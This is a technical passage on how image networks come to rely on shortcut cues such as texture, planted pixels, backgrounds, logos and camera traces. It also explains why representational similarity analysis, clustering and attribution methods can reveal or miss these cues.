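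When several features predict the same label, a feature's variance is a better guide to how much a network uses it. For example, texture had more variance than Encoder A's other cue and influenced the readout far more. Lampinen and colleagues found a related effect when they trained new classifiers on the finished network's embeddings, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on the two features about equally when both were weak predictors, and increasingly favoured the easy one as both became stronger predictors.

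An ordinary image classifier is in this second situation, because texture, shape and background all predict the same label. A cue with a large share of the embedding therefore has an advantage in any readout trained on ordinary images. This may partly explain why Hermann and colleagues' readout, trained on ordinary photographs, still favoured texture at a layer from which shape was easy to decode.

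### Comparing distance tables

RSA correlates tables of distances, so it can compare two networks without matching up their units. The table below gives the distances for the toy embedding (3e, p), a network that keeps only the easy feature (3e, 0), and one that keeps only the hard feature (0, p).

| Pair of inputs | Both features | Easy only | Hard only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same in both features | 0 | 0 | 0 |
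| Differ only in the hard feature | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Differ only in the easy feature | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Differ in both features | 6.3 | 6 | 2 |

In a large, balanced set of inputs, these four kinds of pair are about equally common. The distances in the network with both features then correlate at 0.96 with those in the easy-only network, but at only 0.22 with those in the hard-only network. By this measure, the network with both features is nearly the same as the easy-only network, even though it does two tasks instead of one.

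Lampinen and colleagues report that trained networks that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard feature did not look particularly similar to each other, although they had all learned the same task.

This can happen with the two ways of checking whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. In the network with units for "at least one" and "both", the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same embedding, while (0, 0) and (1, 1) are far apart. In the network with units for "only the first" and "only the second", the reverse is true. Across the six pairs of inputs, the distances in the two networks correlate at −0.79, even though both networks always give the right answer.

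Lampinen and colleagues caution against dismissing the prominent features. The easy feature plays an important causal role in the network's behaviour, and the two-task network resembles the easy-only network because some of their computations are similar, but the comparison misses the rest of what the two-task network computes. They also doubt that interventions alone would reveal the rest, because researchers tend to intervene on features they have already found with methods like regression, PCA or clustering. An intervention can confirm that a feature matters without revealing whether others matter too.

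### Planted pixels

In the experiments with easy and hard features, networks that computed the same thing could look different under RSA. Networks that classify by different cues can also look alike, and this error is more relevant to texture bias. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) call it the "mimic effect" in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*.

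The first example uses points on a plane and two systems that compare them differently. One measures the distance between two points, and the other measures the angle between their directions from the origin. The points form two clusters, centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1) in one dataset and on (1, 1) and (8, 8) in another. The centres are 9.9 apart in both datasets, but the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.25 in the first and exactly 1 in the second, where both centres lie in the same direction. The two systems therefore produce highly correlated tables for the first dataset and weakly correlated ones for the second, although neither system has changed.

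Dujmović and colleagues then trained a VGG-16 image classifier on CIFAR-10 and calculated the typical distances between the ten classes in its last convolutional layer. They also made versions of the dataset in which every image had one added pixel, whose position depended on the image's class. In one version, they chose the ten positions so that the distances between them had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the network's distances between classes. In the others, the two sets of distances were uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

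To see why the positions matter, suppose an ordinary network puts cats and dogs close together and ships far from both, while two other networks place each class according to the position of its pixel along a line.

| Pair of classes | Ordinary network | Pixels: cat 0, dog 1, ship 5 | Pixels: cat 0, dog 5, ship 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Cat and ship | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Dog and ship | 4 | 4 | 4 |

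The pixel network with the first arrangement correlates with the ordinary network at 0.97, and the one with the second arrangement correlates at −0.69. Both follow the same rule, and a dot is the only information either has about cats, dogs or ships.

The trained networks behaved similarly. All those trained with planted pixels classified images perfectly when the pixel was present and were near chance without it, while the ordinary network was equally accurate either way. On images with pixels, the networks whose pixel positions followed the ordinary network's class distances had RSA scores close to the ceiling, which was about the score for two ordinarily trained networks compared with each other. The other two arrangements scored much lower. Without the pixels, all three kinds of pixel network had low scores.

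The pixel networks started from ImageNet weights, so they might have kept some ordinary object features that their readouts did not use. Dujmović and colleagues reply that this would not explain why the score depended on where they put the pixels. The three kinds of network were otherwise the same, so the pixel positions must have produced at least most of the difference in score.

### Comparisons with monkey and human brains

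Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with existing recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. The monkeys had looked at 3,200 images from eight categories. The researchers added a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels to each image and again chose its position by category. This time, the distances between patch positions either matched or did not match the distances between categories in the monkeys' brain responses. They trained the networks on the patched images from random weights, which rules out features left over from ImageNet training.

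The networks with matching patch positions had the same RSA score with the monkey brain as a network trained on ImageNet and then on the unaltered images. But they relied entirely on the patch, and without it their accuracy was around chance. Networks with uncorrelated or negatively correlated patch positions had significantly lower RSA scores.

This is strong evidence that a high score doesn't prove that the network and the brain use the same cue, but the experiment is artificial. The researchers used the brain data to choose the patch positions, and the monkeys saw the images without patches. In an ordinary RSA study, a misleading cue would have to be in the images already and happen to produce distances between images that match the brain data.

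Their last experiment makes such a coincidence more plausible. They used 910 images of human and animal faces and bodies, natural objects and artificial objects, and placed the pixels by hand to match the hierarchy of categories, without using any brain data. For example, pixels for living things were closer to each other than to those for inanimate things, and pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. The resulting networks had the same RSA score with human inferior temporal cortex as a network trained on ordinary images, while networks with randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower.

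Texture could have the same effect, because related animals tend to share a covering as well as a body plan. So a network that used only fur could have a distance table much like that of a person who uses shape. The correlation of 0.55 that Mahner and colleagues found between people and VGG-16 doesn't rule this out.

Dujmović and colleagues conclude that the mistaken inference is "not just possible but also probable". Their evidence shows that it is possible and makes it plausible, but they acknowledge that they can't tell whether such cues explain the scores in existing studies. A planted pixel predicts the category perfectly and has exactly the distances the researchers gave it, whereas natural texture follows the hierarchy more loosely.

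### How defenders of RSA answer

Researchers who develop RSA argue that the distance table is informative if analysed properly. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) presents methods to test whether a comparison between models would hold for new subjects and new images. The methods repeatedly resample both subjects and images, and check each model's predictions on data not used to fit it. They reached valid conclusions in tests on simulated data from neural networks, where the true model was known. The paper also argues that the full table, with suitable treatment of noise, captures the information available to any linear readout, whereas a single decoder reveals only part of it.

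The toy networks support this argument. In the network with both features, the squared distances are 0, 4, 36 and 40, because a difference in the easy feature adds 36 and a difference in the hard one adds 4. A regression of the squared distances on those two kinds of difference would recover both features, whereas the simple correlation of 0.96 with the easy-only network hid the hard one.

This method needs a list of candidate features and images in which they vary separately. In ordinary images, pairs that differ in texture also differ in shape, so the regression can't separate the two features' contributions to the distances between embeddings. More statistics can't solve this problem. If fur and body plan always go together in a collection of images, they also go together in every resample of it. Dujmović and colleagues make the same objection to cross-validation and similar controls when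 the misleading cue is unknown and runs through the whole dataset.

RSA can detect that two encoders rely on different cues if the images are chosen well. Encoder A relies mainly on texture and encoder C mainly on shape, but their RSA correlation is 1 on ordinary images. The correlation falls to 0.44 when the images include all four combinations of texture and shape equally often. It stays above zero because each encoder also keeps some information about the other cue.

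Critics and defenders largely agree on this remedy. Dujmović and colleagues say they object to certain inferences from RSA, not to the method itself. They recommend comparing systems on more varied sets of images, running controlled experiments that manipulate one property at a time, and using "controversial stimuli", images for which rival models make different predictions. Their own results show this can work, since the mimicking networks' scores dropped when the pixels were removed. They also support comparing a system's table with tables built from explicit hypotheses, such as one based only on image brightness.

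### From small networks to ImageNet classifiers

Lampinen and colleagues' networks had to compute every feature because each feature had its own output, but ImageNet classifiers have no such requirement. If texture already predicts the label, training may suppress shape or never develop it fully, so a feature that explains little of the variance could be either weak or fully computed. The small networks show that a feature missing from a plot may still be in use, but not how often this happens with photographs.

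The direction of the effect is also hard to predict. Lampinen and colleagues trained convolutional networks on synthetic pictures to report an object's colour, texture and shape. In networks without residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it to later layers, colour accounted for the largest share of the variance in the final pooling layer. ResNets, which have these connections, strongly favoured shape, although they still learned colour fastest and shape slowest. In another experiment, each picture had three objects and the networks reported yes-or-no features. Both designs favoured colour and texture over shape, but the differences had nearly vanished by the layer just before the scores. Since ResNets can represent shape strongly, the prominence of texture in ImageNet ResNets must depend partly on their task and training images.

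Lampinen and colleagues cite a study by Fel and colleagues (2024) of ResNets trained on ImageNet, which found that simpler features tended to appear earlier in training and to matter more for the network's decisions, though more complex features still contributed. The learning order matches that of the small networks, but the result also suggests that in a classifier with one label per image, simple features may be prominent because the network relies on them more.

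The argument about RSA carries over more directly, because it depends on the images and not on the size of the network. Whenever two cues have similar distances across a set of photographs, RSA on those photographs can't reveal which one a network uses. How often this happens is an open question. A 2024 workshop paper by Dujmović's team, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, argues that such cues "likely exist" in the datasets researchers use now. An earlier version of the team's main paper, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, cites a finding that correlations between human visual cortex and neural networks ranged from near the ceiling to none, depending on the images. This variation could arise because only some image sets contain misleading cues, or because networks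 represent familiar photographs much as people do but fail on unusual ones. Only images that separate the cues can distinguish these explanations.

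## Cases in which the embedding itself shows the shortcut

The cue that shapes an embedding can stay hidden only if the cue and the class always occur together. Most real datasets contain exceptions, such as dark-haired women in a dataset where blond hair usually goes with being female. With enough exceptions, ordinary tools such as k-means and average distances can often reveal the cue.

### Gender in a network that sorts hair

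In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) trained a network on CelebA portraits to tell blond hair from other hair, then ran k-means on the embeddings of the training pictures. They measured how pure the clusters were by hair colour and by gender, although the network was trained without gender labels.

| Number of clusters | Purity by hair colour | Purity by gender |
|---|---|---|
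| 4 | 95.55% | 96.48% |
| 8 | 97.01% | 97.32% |
| 16 | 97.00% | 97.80% |

The correlation between gender and hair colour does not fully explain the last column. If the clusters followed hair colour alone, the non-blond clusters would mix men and women, and purity by gender would be much lower. K-means must therefore have split the non-blond people by gender, a distinction the task did not require.

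The table doesn't show where the rare blond men lie in the embedding, which matters most for the classifier's errors. Purity by hair colour would fall by only about one percentage point if they all lay among non-blond men, and purity by gender would fall by about the same amount if they all lay among blond women, so either arrangement could fit the high purities. Accuracy is more informative here. A ResNet-18 trained for this task classified only 48.5% of the blond men correctly.

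Le and colleagues also used the clusters to repair the network. In any cluster where at least 90% of the pictures belonged to one class, they treated the remaining pictures as likely exceptions and included them in a small training set with equal numbers of blond and non-blond people. They then removed about half of the network's weights, choosing which to keep with a training objective that pulls together pictures of the same class from different clusters and pushes apart pictures from the same cluster. They fine-tuned the remaining network on the small training set. For a ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy rose from 49.7% to 89.7%.

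In a ResNet-18, breaking up the clusters without fine-tuning gave a worst-group accuracy of 43.7%, no better than the original network. Retraining only the readout on the small training set gave 79.5%, and the full procedure gave 89.6%. The clusters could still have been harmful, since a network that has just lost half its weights usually needs fine-tuning. But retraining the readout doesn't change the embeddings, so much of the reliance on gender disappeared while the gender clusters remained.

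### When the background counts as much as the class

UrbanCars is a collection of composite pictures of city and country cars. Each car usually has a matching background and a matching object nearby, such as a fire hydrant for a city car or a cow for a country car. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the pictures' embeddings from an unchanged CLIP encoder.

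| Pair of pictures | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Same class, same background | 0.630 |
| Same class, different background | 0.589 |
| Different class, same background | 0.584 |

Changing the background lowers embedding similarity by 0.041, almost as much as changing the class, which lowers it by 0.046. This is a problem for pictures that break the usual pattern, such as a city car in the countryside. Its typical similarity to its own class is 0.589, because most other city cars have a city background. Its typical similarity to country cars, the wrong class, is only 0.005 lower, at 0.584, because most of them share its background.

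An ordinary city car on a city street has a much larger lead. Its typical similarity to its own class is 0.630. Mertia and colleagues report that pairs from different classes have a mean similarity of 0.551, and that 9.5% of these pairs share a background. If s is the car's similarity to a typical country car, then 0.095 × 0.584 + 0.905 × s = 0.551, where 0.584 is the mean similarity of the pairs that share a background. This gives s ≈ 0.548 and a lead of about 0.08.

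These leads correspond closely to distance from a decision boundary. CLIP's embeddings are scaled to length 1, so a picture's average similarity to a class is its dot product with the class mean. If the means are equally long, the nearest-mean rule picks the class with the higher average. Individual similarities vary by far more than 0.005, so many city cars in the countryside could end up on the wrong side of the boundary. A cow beside the car would only have to lower the picture's average similarity to the car class by another 0.005 for the wrong class to take the lead.

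The accuracies fit this explanation. A new linear readout trained on the unchanged embeddings was right more than 80% of the time overall, but only 38.71% of the time in the worst group of pictures where both background and object pointed to the other class, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Training pictures that broke the usual pattern lay on average 47% of the way towards the opposite class.

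The most similar pairs from different classes show the shortcut more clearly than the averages do. Mertia and colleagues selected the 986 most similar pairs out of 16 million. Of these, 94.8% shared the background, the object or both, compared with 18.1% of all pairs. Almost half shared both, compared with 0.9% of all pairs. Finding the pairs required only class labels, but checking what they shared also required background and object labels.

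To test whether this geometry affects decisions, they trained a linear map W that pushes the selected pairs apart and pulls together dissimilar pictures of the same class. They then trained a new readout on the transformed embeddings, using the same pictures as before, and accuracy in the worst group rose from 38.71% to 81.18%. Changing the distances therefore changed what the readout learned.

CLIP's embedding already contained the information about the car. Applying a readout with weights u to Wx gives the score u·(Wx) = (Wᵀu)·x, which is also a linear readout of the original embedding x. Apart from the rescaling to length 1, a better readout alone could have done everything the map does, so most of this error was a readout gap.

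Removing a visible cue can also reduce accuracy. PRISM, an earlier method, uses text descriptions of a cue to find and suppress its direction in CLIP's embedding. Even with correct descriptions of both cues, it lowered worst-group accuracy to 17.74%. Mertia and colleagues suggest that the directions for background and object overlap, so suppressing one leaves part of the other. The shortcut was weaker in some other encoders. Without correction, worst-group accuracy was 62.90% with SigLIP and 80.65% with DINOv3, which was trained on images alone.

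### Tracing a similarity back to the pictures

Average similarities by background help only someone who already suspects the background. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used a method that doesn't require naming possible shortcuts in advance. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people watching him. A later version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

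The method, BiLRP, explains the dot product of two embeddings, which is calculated by multiplying the two pictures' values for each entry and adding the products. For each entry in each embedding, BiLRP works backwards through the network, dividing the entry's value among the inputs to each layer according to how much they contributed, until every region of the picture has a share. Then, for each pair of regions, one from each picture, it multiplies their shares for each entry and adds the products over all entries.

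For example, suppose an embedding entry is 3 for one picture (2 from a face and 1 from a fish) and 4 for another (3 from a face and 1 from a fish). The product is 12, of which 6 comes from the two faces, 1 from the two fish, and 5 from combining a face in one picture with a fish in the other. Half of the similarity therefore comes from the faces alone. This calculation divides up the similarity without intervening on anything, so an experiment is still needed to confirm the result.

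Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to encoders trained without class labels. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to give altered versions of the same picture similar embeddings, while CLIP learns from captions. In CLIP, a text logo in the corner contributed to the similarity between pictures of garbage trucks. For some kinds of fish, the similarity came largely from the people holding them, from their faces in CLIP and their bodies in SimCLR and Barlow Twins.

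Linear readouts were trained to classify eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish. The truck test inserted a similar logo into every picture. The fish test used only the pictures that contained people and reweighted the classes so that the presence of a person was less informative.

| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with added logo | Fish | Fish pictures with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
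| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained on class labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo test is strong evidence that the CLIP classifier used the cue. A t-SNE plot of CLIP's embeddings separated pictures with the logo from those without it, while the plots for the other encoders did not. Only CLIP lost much accuracy, and 55.1% of its errors were trucks that it labelled as garbage trucks. When Kauffmann and colleagues removed a few of the early feature maps that responded most to text, accuracy on pictures with the logo returned to 85.0%.

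The fish test is less convincing because the selected pictures may be harder for other reasons. CLIP and the label-trained network did even worse on the fish pictures without people, at 82.5% and 81.9%. Only Barlow Twins did clearly worse with people than without them (75.6% against 81.1%). In the t-SNE maps, pictures with people lay close together for every encoder, including the label-trained one. Yet heatmaps of that network's decisions highlighted mainly the fish, so the network seems to have grouped pictures by a cue that its readout hardly used.

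Kauffmann and colleagues also studied chest X-rays with PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. Using BiLRP, they traced the similarity between COVID-19 patients' scans to text-like annotations on the images. In a t-SNE map, the clusters matched the source of the scans better than the diagnosis. A classifier trained on these embeddings had a balanced accuracy of 88.6% overall but 75.2% on the more varied of the two sources. There, it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 10 of only 25 COVID-negative scans (40%). The researchers did not remove or exchange the annotations, so the evidence that these caused the errors is indirect.

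### Traces of the camera

Some cues are invisible even to someone who examines the pictures closely. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, trained linear probes to recover facts about how a photograph was taken or processed. These are their results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with the accuracy expected from guessing if all options were equally common:

| Property | Options | Guessing | Probe |
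|---|---|---|---|
| Camera maker | 9 | 11.1% | 23.8% |
| Lens aperture | 17 | 5.9% | 11.9% |
| JPEG compression | 6 | 16.7% | 37.3% |
| Resizing | 3 | 33.3% | 63.4% |

The embedding therefore contains some information about the camera, though not enough for a linear probe to identify the maker reliably.

To test whether these traces interfere with recognition, Stojnić and colleagues classified ImageNet pictures by the labels of their nearest neighbours. In one condition, only the reference pictures of the correct class had the same JPEG compression as the test picture. In the other, only the reference pictures of the other classes did. Accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points between the two conditions, and by 4.2 points in the same test with resizing.

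The camera can't be changed after a photograph is taken, so this test used matched pictures taken with phones and digital cameras. The task was to find a picture with the same content taken with the other type of camera. The success rate differed by 3.5 points depending on whether the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query or from the other type. The camera can therefore change which picture is nearest. But both tests use distances between embeddings, so they don't show whether these traces would change the output of the network's own readout, which may give them little weight.

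Stojnić and colleagues argue that the traces come from correlations in the training data. In a large collection of captioned photographs, for instance, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. To test this, they assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings and varied how often its training pictures had that setting. As the link between class and setting became stronger, both the settings and unrelated properties such as the camera maker became easier to decode. Neighbour-based accuracy eventually fell on the original test pictures but rose on test pictures with the planted link, so the embedding had come to depend on compression to separate the classes.

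With ordinary training, JPEG settings were easiest to decode from the middle layers of the network, but with a strong planted link, decoding kept improving through the deeper layers. The usual correlations in ImageNet are much weaker, and simple changes to training reduce their effect. Adding random colour changes, blur and greyscale conversion cut the camera effect from 3.5 to 1.6 points, while neighbour-based accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 78.2% to 77.3%.

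### What decides whether a shortcut shows

A shortcut cue becomes visible in an embedding only when it varies separately from the class. Stojnić and colleagues showed this with t-SNE maps of two classes in which every image appeared at two JPEG settings. In the network trained with a different JPEG setting for each class, the images separated by setting, and the classes were almost completely mixed. If the mapped images had kept that pairing, the same network could have produced two neat clusters that matched the labels.

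When a cue varies within only one class, clusters can reveal the cue but not its effect on the other class. In a skin cancer dataset that Le and colleagues used, nearly half of the harmless cases have coloured patches on the skin, and none of the malignant cases do. Clusters within the harmless class could reveal the patches. To test whether a patch would affect the diagnosis of a cancer, Le and colleagues had to add patches artificially to images of malignant cases. The ordinary network classified only 34.4% of these images correctly, its lowest accuracy for any group.

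The number of clusters matters because k-means splits the data along the largest differences first. Suppose four equal-sized groups of images lie at (±3, ±1), where the first number depends on the class and the second on a spurious cue. The best division into two clusters separates the classes, but each cluster contains equal numbers of images with and without the cue. A division into four clusters separates the images by both class and cue. On CelebA, Le and colleagues' repair method worked poorly and unreliably with fewer than eight clusters, probably because coarser clusters mixed the groups that the method needed to separate.

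More clusters help only if the cue makes the embeddings different enough. In the t-SNE map of the ordinary ImageNet network, images with the two JPEG settings mostly overlapped, although a probe could detect compression and compression slightly affected the nearest neighbours. A cue can also be decodable and used without being prominent, as Lampinen and colleagues found in networks that computed an easy and a hard feature.

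Somebody also has to recognise the cue. K-means can group pictures of bearded men without any labels, and a person looking at them would probably notice the beards. But two groups that differ only in JPEG compression could look identical. BiLRP can highlight a logo that nobody had thought to look for, but a heatmap that highlights regions is less helpful for a trace spread across the whole picture. Finding such a trace requires a record of how each picture was made, or a second copy processed differently.
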